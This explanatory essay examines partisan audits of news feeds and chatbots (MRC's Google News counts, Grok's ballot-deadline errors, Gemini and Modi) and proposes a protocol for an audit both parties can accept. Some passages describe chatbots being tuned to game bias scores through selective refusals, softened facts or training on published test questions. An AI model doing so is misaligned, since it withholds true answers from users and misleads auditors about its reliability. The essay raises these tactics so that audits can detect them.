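The Media Research Center, a conservative group founded in 1987 to document liberal bias in the media, published a series of reports on Google in 2026, the most prominent of which was about Google News. The reports show how a count of sources is used to make a political claim, though they don't measure factual errors by chatbots.

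MRC's researchers recorded the top 20 stories on Google News at about 8:30 each morning and classified the outlets using AllSides ratings (NewsBusters, *314-11*). In February 2026, 487 stories came from rated outlets. Of these, 314 (64%) were from left-leaning outlets and 11 (2%) from right-leaning ones, according to MRC's president, David Bozell (*The Watchdog with David Bozell*). The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, promoted the result (Mediaite, *Karoline Leavitt Pushes Right-Wing Report Claiming Google News is ‘Massively Biased’*).

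AllSides found a similar imbalance in its own audit of Google News in 2025, with 73% of top articles from left-leaning outlets and 1% from right-leaning ones. So the imbalance doesn't depend on MRC's counting, although both results depend on the same outlet ratings. Google dismissed the AllSides audit as "arbitrary ratings and a tiny two-week snapshot", according to the Dallas Express.

Neither count shows how many stories from each side an impartial ranking would include. The Economist's *Google rewards reputable reporting, not left-wing politics* describes an earlier attempt to estimate this by modelling how often each outlet should appear in Google's search results, partly from measures of trustworthiness. The magazine found no general bias towards left-wing sites. *The New York Times* appeared more often than predicted in searches for "Trump", as did Fox News in searches for "crime".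 The magazine acknowledged that its model would be partisan if the fact-checkers and Pulitzer voters it relied on were.

#### The reports on Platner and El-Sayed

In July 2026, MRC accused Google and Apple of shielding two Democratic Senate candidates, Graham Platner in Maine and Abdul El-Sayed in Michigan. It found no stories about Platner's controversies, which included a Nazi symbol tattoo, in either company's top 20 morning stories from November 1 to May 30. It also identified at least 112 stories from right-leaning outlets that had not appeared there.

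Berrien reports in *How Big Tech Kept Graham Platner Looking Like The Good Guy* that the feeds carried only one article about Platner in those seven months. Two feeds of 20 stories over 211 mornings have about 8,440 places for stories, so they carried almost no coverage of him, favourable or unfavourable. Twelve negative stories appeared on July 7 and 8. MRC linked the change to a poll that showed Platner losing, but he was also facing new allegations of rape and sexual assault, and he withdrew that week. A count of critical stories about his Republican opponent, Susan Collins, would help show whether the feeds shielded Platner or ignored most Senate candidates.

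The El-Sayed report found no negative headlines about him up to July 21, against 117 critical stories published elsewhere. In Straight Arrow's *Google disputes report it shielded Abdul El-Sayed from critical news stories*, Google objected that MRC had checked once a day from a single account, while Google News updates constantly and adapts to each user's interests and location. MRC's Dan Schneider compared the daily check to a periodic blood test and said that checks at other times had made no meaningful difference. That answers the objection about timing but not the one about location, since MRC tested from one place. Straight Arrow also noted that the report contains no evidence that either company reviewed a particular story and rejected it. Google could settle much of the dispute by publishing its data on what Michigan users saw.

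### Complaints about Grok

The best-documented complaint about Grok harming a Democrat came from election officials. Within hours of Joe Biden's withdrawal on July 21, 2024, Grok was falsely telling users that the ballot deadline had passed in nine states, including Pennsylvania and Michigan, which implied that Kamala Harris could not appear on the ballot there. On August 5, five secretaries of state complained to Elon Musk in a letter published by the Minnesota Secretary of State (2024). CNN's *Election officials urge Elon Musk to stop his AI chatbot* describes the group as bipartisan.

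The officials' complaint was narrower than Blackburn's. They identified a false statement, objected that X had taken ten days to correct it, and asked X to send users with election questions to CanIVote.org (Minnesota Secretary of State, *Secretary Simon Joins Four Secretaries of State in Letter to X Corporation*, 2024). X then changed Grok, according to Fernando (2024), and The Decoder (2024) reports that Grok now directed such users to Vote.gov.

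The error could have hurt only Harris, because only the Democrats were replacing their nominee. But it is not evidence that Grok makes more errors about Democrats than about Republicans. To learn whether Grok would have made the same mistake about a Republican, an auditor would have to ask it about comparable late replacements in both parties, perhaps in state races.

Democrats' later objections to Grok have often been about its owner and the government's use of it. In September 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned a Defense Department contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, citing antisemitic posts Grok produced that July. Those posts were a serious failure, but they don't show how accurately Grok describes Democratic politicians. The February 2025 instruction that shielded Musk and Trump from criticism is stronger evidence of political favour.

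### A dispute in India

In February 2024, an Indian user posted screenshots of Gemini's answers about whether various leaders were fascists. Gemini wrote that some experts had described Narendra Modi's policies as fascist, but its answers about Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky were much more cautious. India's junior IT minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said the answer about Modi broke Indian law. Google replied that it had worked quickly to address the problem and that Gemini could be unreliable on political topics.

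The user had run a small name-swap test, which is better evidence than a single answer about Modi. But chatbots' answers vary between attempts, and a filter for American election questions may have caused the cautious answer about Trump. "Fascist" is also a contested description, and Gemini had attributed it to experts. The screenshots show uneven caution, but not a factual error.

In a March 2024 advisory, the Indian government told platforms to seek permission before releasing unreliable AI models. It dropped that requirement two weeks later. Google also restricted Gemini's answers about India's coming election. The company had announced plans for election restrictions the previous December, so the dispute over Modi was not the only reason.

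### Recurring moves

Selecting examples can make almost any group look like the target. In August 2026, Google's AI summaries told some people who searched for phrases such as "I am alone with a Muslim" to call 911 if they felt unsafe. Islam Channel's *I am alone with a Muslim* reported accusations of Islamophobia and contrasted the answer with a milder one about Israelis. In *Call 911?*, Pariseau (2026) wrote for MRC that similar answers about Christians and white people revealed "apparently racist and anti-Christian programming". Shopifreaks' *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews* (2026) lists further warnings about Africans, Indians and Pakistanis. Google admitted the answers were poor and said the inconsistent warnings weren't unique to any one group. Repeated searches for a fixed list of groups would have shown whether the summaries warned about some groups more often than others.

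Reporting an audit's total as one side's count can exaggerate a real imbalance. MRC counted 620 top stories on Apple News in January 2026, or 20 a day. Its site NewsBusters classified 440 as coming from left-leaning outlets, 180 from centrist outlets and none from right-leaning ones. The White House then wrote that Apple had "promoted 620 stories from left-leaning organizations", and NewsBusters' *Today's Highlights* (2026) called it a "620-0 left-to-right ratio". Both had added the centrist stories to the left's total, and the correct ratio was 440 to 0.

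The choice of labels, like the choice of denominator, can affect the figure an audit reports. In 2018, many people repeated a claim that 96% of Google News results about Trump came from left-wing outlets. PolitiFact objected that the study behind the claim put large national news organisations in the same "left" category as openly liberal sites, which guaranteed a high figure. PolitiFact disclosed that the study had also labelled PolitiFact itself left of centre.

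Other tests leave out the comparison. On February 20, 2026, MRC asked Google and Meta AI, "When did he lie to the media?" Both answered about Trump. MRC Free Speech America (2026) reports no matching question, such as "When did he tell the truth to the media?" Trump is the sitting president, and both answers drew on a Wikipedia article about his false claims. If both also answered about Trump when a flattering question said only "he," the result would reflect his prominence. Proof News's 2024 test was unbalanced in the other direction, with most of its questions about Harris.

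Schneider concluded from MRC's test that "Google and Meta AI hate President Donald Trump". That conclusion attributes intent to the models, but the answer has simpler explanations. The commentator who blamed Democrats for the anonymous news sites that NPR investigated made a similar leap.

Finally, a headline can quote half of a mixed finding. Ruiz (2026), in *247-to-29 Imbalance*, reports MRC's Google News searches for 50 Republican and 50 Democratic members or former members of Congress. The headline says that Google "Floods GOP Lawmaker Searches with Leftist Outlets", but the 247 and 29 combine both parties:

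| Stories returned by MRC's searches | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| From left-leaning outlets | 120 | 127 |
| From right-leaning outlets | 23 | 6 |
| Right-leaning share of the two | 16% | 5% |

Left-leaning outlets dominated for both parties, but right-leaning outlets had a larger share in searches for Republicans than for Democrats. Ruiz gives these figures in the article, so anyone who reads past the headline can correct it. Someone who quoted only ChatGPT's result from the Just Facts test of 100 falsehoods would make the same mistake, because Grok's gap was in the opposite direction.

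### Rules for AI sold to the US government

The executive order of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", covers language models that federal agencies buy. It doesn't regulate the chatbots companies offer to the public. Its first principle requires models to be truthful when users ask for facts, giving priority to accuracy and acknowledging uncertainty. Its second requires them to be ideologically neutral and bans intentionally encoding partisan judgments.

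Under the order, agencies write these principles into their contracts. If a vendor breaks them and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model. A vendor can show it is neutral by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or evaluations, without handing over the model's weights.

The White House budget office issued memorandum M-26-04 in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Vendors have to supply basic documents, including an acceptable-use policy and a description of the model, and give users a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies can ask for more, such as the results of bias tests.

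Neither document limits how much a model's error rates can differ between parties or specifies how to measure the difference. A model that often invented facts about both parties could meet the neutrality principle but fail the truthfulness principle. Because the ban on partisan judgments depends on intent, an audit of error rates is more relevant to truthfulness than to neutrality.

Officials can also apply pressure through other laws. After MRC's study of Apple News, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson wrote to Apple's chief executive that the company had "suppressed" conservative outlets. According to Fortune (2026), Ferguson believes the commission is not the "speech police" but can protect consumers from material misrepresentations and omissions.

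### How pressure can distort the scores

A company under pressure can improve its score without improving its chatbot. Suppose the chatbot answers 1,000 questions about each party's politicians, with 40 errors for Party A and 80 for Party B. The company then makes it refuse half of the questions about Party B, chosen at random:

| | Party A | Party B before | Party B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 960 | 920 | 460 |
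| Wrong answers | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| Refusals | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Error rate per question | 4% | 8% | 4% |
| Error rate per answer | 4% | 8% | 8% |

The gap in errors per question disappears, but users lose 460 correct answers about Party B, and the remaining answers are no more reliable. An auditor can detect this by publishing all three counts.

Softening true statements is harder to detect. If 30 politicians from one party and 10 from the other have ethics findings against them, an accurate chatbot will mention more findings about the first party. A company that wanted equal numbers could have the chatbot omit or vaguely describe the findings against 20 of the first party's politicians. The chatbot would make no new false statements, so its error rates would not change. Only checking its answers for omissions against official records would reveal the change.

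The Apple News case shows that a better score can mean little. Apple ended a 99-day run without a right-leaning outlet in its top stories by linking to a Fox News report on the death of the actor James Van Der Beek. The right-leaning share for February rose to 2%, according to NewsBusters' *Apple News After Viral MRC Study, Ups Right-Leaning Outlets Inclusion*, and Bozell said that "pressure works". Apple may have made the change for other reasons. Either way, the report on an actor's death counted as much as a political story, because MRC's measure classifies outlets rather than individual stories.

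In response to the chatbot complaints, Google withdrew Gemma from one website, which reduced access but didn't correct copies that people had already downloaded. X directed Grok's users to an official source, which was a sensible remedy for questions about deadlines but wouldn't correct a false biography. None of these cases shows a company making its chatbot less truthful to satisfy critics, but a target based on one number could reward a company for doing so.

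### The case for partisan audits

People with a political motive look for errors that others miss. A general accuracy test of Gemma would probably never have included a question about whether Blackburn had been accused of rape, and a company has little reason to search for defamatory statements about each of its critics. Starbuck says he began reporting false claims about himself in 2023. Those reports concerned errors that an engineer could reproduce and investigate, whatever the court decides about Google's intent.

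Complaints can also lead to quick fixes. Islam Channel reports that after people criticized the advice Google's AI summary gave about being alone with a Muslim, the summary changed to say that this was "completely normal, safe". They didn't need to prove a pattern to show that the first answer was wrong.

Others can also check a partisan audit if its publisher gives enough detail. MRC gave the exact wording and date of its question about lying to the media, so anyone could have tried the missing comparison. It also published its counts for both parties in the search test, and those counts contradict the headline. Opponents have a strong motive to find mistakes in such work, and they don't need to trust the people who produced it to do so. Pariseau (2026), in *Google Tries, Fails to Rebut MRC Special Report*, accused Google of answering with "a few quick dismissals and an ad hominem attack".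 A company that repeated the test and released its own results would be harder to accuse of that.

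## Designing an audit that opponents can accept

Someone who dislikes an audit's result can usually blame one of the auditor's choices, such as the list of politicians, the graders or the denominator of the error rate. The auditor's best defence is to hear objections from people in both parties and settle these choices before collecting any answers.

### The protocol step by step

A full audit has eight steps. Each answers a common attack and leaves another open:

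| Step | Attack it answers | Attack it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim in one sentence | The auditor changed the claim to fit the results | The claim concerns the wrong thing, such as errors instead of refusals |
| 2. Fix the roster and the rule for assigning factions | The auditor picked politicians the chatbot gets wrong | Users never ask about most people on the roster |
| 3. Write matched questions | One party got harder questions | The choice of topics favours one party |
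| 4. Fix the reference sources | The auditor used whichever source contradicted the chatbot | The sources are slanted or incomplete |
| 5. Preregister the analysis and the size of gap that matters | The auditor tried analyses until one gave a gap | Another reasonable analysis would give a different result |
| 6. Run the questions in random order over a few days, and save every answer | One party's questions ran on a bad day | The company has updated the chatbot since |
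| 7. Grade blind | Graders were harsher on the party they dislike | Graders recognised the politicians anyway |
| 8. Publish everything | The auditor hid inconvenient results | Companies can train on the questions |

The claim being tested should name the product, the politicians, the outcome and the denominator, as in "In its free app, with web search on, this chatbot gives more false answers per question about one party's members of Congress than about the other's." An auditor who sets out to show only that "the chatbot is biased" can later pick whichever measure shows a gap.

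To preregister an audit, the auditor files a dated plan in a public registry before collecting answers. The plan names the main comparison, explains how graders will code refusals and lists the reasons for discarding a response. It also covers foreseeable problems, such as an update to the chatbot halfway through. The auditor can depart from the plan, but has to list each change and report the results with and without it.

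The plan also needs to state how large a gap matters, because even a trivial gap can be statistically significant in a large enough audit. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports this problem in twelve tests of bias in AI judges. Almost every test would have counted as a bias on significance alone, because even a handful of changed verdicts is significant when a judge reliably repeats its verdicts. The median judge from 2026 was biased in six tests with a margin of 2 changed verdicts per 100, and in three with a margin of 10. In a party audit, the same margin should apply in both directions, so that neither side can demand a stricter standard for errors about its own politicians.

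### Adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, people who expect opposite results design the test together and agree beforehand on what each result would mean. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman pioneered the method out of frustration with debates in which scholars talked past each other. *Bioethics and the value of disagreement* gives four steps: identify the exact disagreement, agree on what evidence would resolve it, gather that evidence together, and publish the results jointly, whichever side they support.

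Mixed teams can catch slanted measures that like-minded researchers would accept. In Times Higher Education's *‘Adversarial collaboration’ makes feuding scholars work together*, the researcher Cory Clark describes a study of whether conservatives are more closed-minded than liberals. A team with members from both sides decided that the usual scales made conservatives look more authoritarian. It discarded all but one of the 50 available tests.

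Diehl, Revers and colleagues (2025) used the method on a similarly partisan question in *Students' motives for restricting academic freedom*. One team expected students to discriminate against conservative views, while the other expected them to care mainly about academic standards and social harm. The teams registered their predictions together, with an impartial referee. Students were 31 percentage points more willing to cancel a talk if its viewpoint was conservative, and 7 points more willing if the speaker was a journalist giving an opinion instead of a professor presenting research.

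Students may have seen the conservative statements as more harmful, so the researchers ran a second experiment that spelled out possible harms on both sides. The effect of a conservative viewpoint shrank to 20 points but was still the largest. The researchers also checked whether each of the four pairs of statements was politically balanced. Only two were, and the results were similar when the analysis was limited to those two.

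The team that expected discrimination also set 20% as a problematic level of support for restrictions, but admitted that the figure was somewhat arbitrary. When a professor presented research with a conservative conclusion, 23% of students would have cancelled the talk and 19% would have withdrawn a teaching offer. These results fall on opposite sides of the 20% threshold but differ by only four percentage points, so an audit should publish its estimates along with any verdict.

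#### How often it settles a dispute

*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) reports responses from 29 of the 87 people contacted, representing 13 of 18 projects. About 34% said that they or their adversary had changed their beliefs, 24% said that neither had, and 41% said it was complicated. No respondent said the results fitted their opponent's view better than their own, and the researchers knew of no collaboration in which one side had openly admitted thorough defeat.

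Most participants still rated the work above their other research, none rated it below, and 27 of the 29 would do it again, though nine of those had reservations. But nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied, so the survey can't be used to estimate how often the method fails. Isch and colleagues identified one pair of teams that gave up on a joint paper and published separately.

Many collaborations never start because both sides have to want one. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* adds that one or two joint experiments won't resolve a decade-long debate, and that a longer programme needs substantial funding. Political groups may be harder to recruit than scholars, since they could lose supporters over an unwelcome result.

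A modest definition of success makes agreement easier. *Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (2026) proposes a condition that lets the advocate keep a theory and the critic keep some doubts. In a chatbot audit, both sides could promise in writing that if the gap falls within the agreed margin, they will say so publicly, whatever they think of the company. The agreement should also let one side publish if the other withdraws.

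Participants in the survey recommended a neutral arbiter whom both sides trust. One arbiter analysed the data and wrote up the results without knowing which experimental condition was which. An audit's arbiter could do the same if the parties were labelled only X and Y.

### Blind grading by both sides

*The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts* (Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer, 2017), the original Austrian manifesto experiment, suggests that human coders rely on party labels when a statement is ambiguous. Vallejo Vera and Driggers ran a later version with language models, in which labels also changed how well the models agreed with people. GPT-4o's agreement with the human coders, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (where 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.68 when statements carried a centre-left label and 0.37 when they carried a far-right one.

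When masking names and parties, the auditor should also remove other giveaways, such as a home state. After grading, each grader guesses the politician's party. If the guesses are right much more than half the time in a two-party audit, the masking has failed for some politicians. The auditor can then check whether the gap in error rates between the parties persists among politicians the graders didn't recognise.

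Narrow questions leave less room for political judgement. Peters and colleagues had AI graders answer only descriptive yes-or-no questions, then used a fixed rule to turn the answers into passes and fails. Agreement between graders was 0.97 to 0.99 on four of the five questions about impartiality. It was 0.79 on the fifth, whether a response had softened a party's rhetoric, which is harder to judge. Auditors comparing errors about each party's politicians can likewise ask graders whether the source confirms that a person chaired a committee, then apply a fixed rule to determine what counts as an error.

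#### When graders split along party lines

Recruiting equal numbers of graders from each party can take effort. When *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation* (2026) collected its data, the survey platform Prolific had about 10,000 active participants who identified as Democrats and 3,000 as Republicans. In the study, pairs of people evaluated social media posts, and open political signalling limited the benefit of working together. Graders in an audit should therefore work alone at first and not learn each other's party.

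Some disagreement will remain. *EVINCE* (2024) describes a study in which Republican annotators often saw news about Republican scandals as negatively biased, while Democrats saw the same coverage as neutral. An auditor can handle such cases with a rule set in advance:

1. At least two graders from each party judge every statement.
2. If graders from the same party disagree, another grader from that party breaks the tie.
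3. If the two parties' graders disagree, the arbiter checks whether an official record settles the matter.
4. If no record does, the statement counts as contested and stays out of the main error rate.

The auditor also calculates the gap separately for each party's graders. If Democratic graders find a gap of one point and Republican graders find a gap of three, the report should give both figures, because their average would hide the disagreement. The arbiter should also check a random sample of the statements that all the graders agreed on, since graders from both parties can overlook the same line in a record.

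#### Panels of AI graders

Choosing AI graders with different political leanings doesn't guarantee a neutral panel. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used Grok-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet because they spanned the range of leanings in its earlier tests. The three agreed closely, with kappas of 0.84 to 0.91. They also scored control responses on a scale where positive scores meant left-leaning. Their average scores were 50.1 for a clearly left-leaning response, −62.3 for a clearly right-leaning one and 15.5 for a balanced one. Only these controls showed that the standard the graders agreed on was off centre.

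Adding graders also helps little if they make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) models a majority vote by giving each item its own chance q that a grader gets it right. The value of q follows a beta distribution with mean p, and a correlation ρ sets how far graders' mistakes coincide. For three graders,

chance that the majority is right = 3E[q²] − 2E[q³]

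where E means the average over all items. If each grader is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, the figure is only 91.2%, barely better than one grader.

### Running every defensible analysis

Preregistration shows that the auditor chose an analysis in advance, but other analyses may have been just as reasonable. For *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues took one claim from each of 100 studies and had at least five researchers independently reanalyse the data behind it. Of the reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite. Only 34% found nearly the same effect size as the original study.

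A multiverse analysis runs all the defensible versions of an analysis and reports all the results. *The Systematic Multiverse Analysis Registration Tool for defining multiverse analyses* (Short, Inceler and colleagues, 2025) describes free software for planning one. The user lists every decision and its options, marks each option as defensible or indefensible, records the reasons, and then removes combinations that make no sense. Readers can then see whether the researchers rejected an option or never considered it.

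Imagine an audit with 320 politicians from each of two parties and 20 questions about each politician, or 6,400 questions per party. The chatbot gives 320 wrong answers about Party A and 384 about Party B. It refuses 256 questions about Party A and 960 about Party B. Two denominators, three treatments of coverage and three sets of grades produce 18 analyses. The grades come from Party A's supporters, Party B's supporters or the full procedure with an arbiter. The table gives the number of analyses with a statistically significant gap:

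| | No adjustment | Matched on coverage | Regression on coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate per question | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Error rate per answer | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

Six of the 18 analyses find a gap. Five of those six use the error rate per answer, and four make no adjustment for coverage. This pattern is more useful than the count, which doesn't mean that the chance of a real gap is one in three. The 18 analyses are not independent evidence, because they all use the same answers, and they also measure different things.

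An audit needs to publish both the direction of its estimates and their statistical significance. *Visualizing vastness* (Krähmer and Young, 2026) re-examines a well-known claim that hurricanes with female names kill more people. Of 1,728 defensible analyses, 98.7% gave a positive estimate, but only 2.1% gave a statistically significant one. A supporter of the claim could quote the first figure and a critic the second.

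Someone who wants to hide a gap in error rates between the parties can add dozens of weak analyses that are unlikely to detect it. *The Comet Toolbox*, a paper on brain imaging, warns that poorly justified analysis options can obscure a plausible effect. Both sides should therefore agree on the list of analyses before the audit begins.

### Public and secret questions

Publishing the prompts, answers, grades and code lets opponents check the work themselves. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* reports an attempt to reproduce the results of 143 papers. Researchers at least approximately reproduced the results of 91% of the papers that shared both data and code, but only 38% of those whose data they had to rebuild from public sources.

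Publishing the questions lets a company train its model on them. The facts are worth learning, but a model that has learned only the 20 audited facts about each senator will score well and still make errors on other questions. Keeping the questions secret prevents this, but then critics can't check them.

One compromise is to publish half of the questions before the audit and the rest afterwards. Representatives of both parties inspect the secret half in advance under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor also publishes a hash of the secret file, a short string calculated from its contents, so that anyone can later confirm that nobody changed the questions.

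The questions stop being secret once the audit runs, because the company's servers receive all of them. Each new round therefore needs new secret questions, drawn by the same rule from the same kinds of fact. Comparing error rates on old and new questions can reveal whether the model was trained on the test. If the error rate falls from 6% to 1% on published questions but stays at 6% on new ones, the model has probably learned the answers to the published questions. If the rate falls to 1% on both, users are getting better answers.

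### Funding and the right of reply

Critics can easily call an audit biased if one party or a competitor of the tested company paid for it. Equal contributions from both sides, or a grant from a funder with no stake in the result, would weaken that objection. The contract should bar funders from changing or delaying the report and guarantee the auditor full payment whatever the result. Free access from the company saves money but lets the company identify the auditor's account, so the auditor should send at least some of the questions from ordinary accounts.

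Before publication, the auditor gives the company and both parties the same period, perhaps two weeks, to challenge individual grades with evidence. The auditor publishes their replies in full. The challenges catch grading mistakes, but they can distort the measured gap in error rates between the parties if one side challenges more grades than the other.

Suppose that in the invented audit, a tenth of the answers graders marked wrong for each party were right. A company that wants a smaller gap challenges only the grades for Party B. The count for Party B falls from 384 to 346 while the count for Party A stays at 320, and the gap shrinks from 1.0 to 0.4 percentage points. To prevent this, the arbiter rechecks a random sample of unchallenged grades for each party, including answers marked correct, and uses the results to correct both parties' rates.

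### Whether people accept corrections from the other side

A fair audit may still fail to persuade people, but studies of fact-checking give some reason for optimism. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) had 705 American adults rate their trust in political headlines on a five-point scale, ask a chatbot about the headlines, and rate them again. They built a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot from GPT-5.1, each with its own instructions and list of news sources. Participants used both chatbots in the first experiment and chose one in the second.

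| Chatbot's verdict | Change in trust, first experiment | Change in trust, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False headline, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True headline, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

The chatbot's politics made little difference. The main exception was true headlines politically distant from the participant, where trust rose less if the chatbot also seemed distant. Human fact-checkers from the other side can be persuasive too. In *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (2025), conservatives rated the accuracy of false pro-conservative news at an average of 4.71 without a warning, 3.19 with a warning from a liberal fact-checker and 2.87 with one from a conservative fact-checker.

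Participants in the chatbot experiments also believed wrong verdicts, so public acceptance of an audit is not evidence that it is right. Both studies concern single news items, and someone who accepts a correction to one headline may still reject a statistical finding about a whole party. When people could choose a chatbot, about 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning one and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. An audit may therefore reach more people if members of both parties present it together.

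### A model results table

The table below gives the full results of the invented audit. The main comparison is the unadjusted error rate per question, with a margin of two points, and all other measures are exploratory. For the 20 standard questions, the intervals are based on an assumed correlation of 0.1 between errors about the same politician.

For the other measures, the auditor asked the chatbot about investigations of 300 politicians per party who had never been investigated, presented it with 400 matched false claims and 400 true claims about each party, and collected a 250-word biography of every politician.

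The main result is inconclusive. The 95% interval includes zero, so the audit doesn't establish a gap in errors. The 90% interval used for the equivalence test runs from −0.1 to 2.1 points, slightly past the margin, so the audit can't rule out a gap larger than the margin either. The clearest difference is that the chatbot refuses far more questions about Party B.

| Measure | Party A | Party B | Gap, B minus A (95% interval) | What the result does not show |
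|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate per question (main comparison) | 5.0% | 6.0% | +1.0 (−0.3 to 2.3) | That the parties get equal treatment, since a gap above two points remains possible |
| Error rate per question, adjusted for coverage | 5.2% | 5.7% | +0.5 (−1.0 to 2.0) | Why the parties' coverage differs |
| Error rate per answer | 5.2% | 7.1% | +1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) | How the chatbot would have answered the refused questions |
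| Refusals | 4.0% | 15.0% | +11.0 (9.3 to 12.7) | Whether a company rule or missing knowledge caused them |
| Correct answers | 91.0% | 79.0% | −12.0 (−14.1 to −9.9) | Whether voters found the missing facts elsewhere |
| Error rate if the chatbot had answered everything | 5–9% | 6–21% | −3 to +16 (limits, before sampling error) | Which value in this range is right |
| Invented investigations | 1.0% | 2.0% | +1.0 (−0.9 to 2.9) | Whether the rates differ, since there were only nine cases |
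| False claims accepted | 8.0% | 9.0% | +1.0 (−2.9 to 4.9) | How the chatbot handles rumours that had no match |
| True claims rejected | 5.0% | 7.0% | +2.0 (−1.3 to 5.3) | Whether the chatbot would volunteer these facts |
| Flattering errors, as a share of errors that flatter or harm | 60% | 57% | −3 (−17 to 11) | Whether the errors changed anyone's opinion |
| Official misconduct findings left out of biographies | 20% | 30% | +10 (−11 to 31) | Whether the omissions were deliberate |
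| Hostile judgements per 1,000 words of biography | 0.8 | 1.0 | +0.2 (−0.1 to 0.5) | Whether readers noticed the tone |
| Defensible analyses with a significant gap in error rates | – | – | 6 of 18 | The probability that a gap exists |
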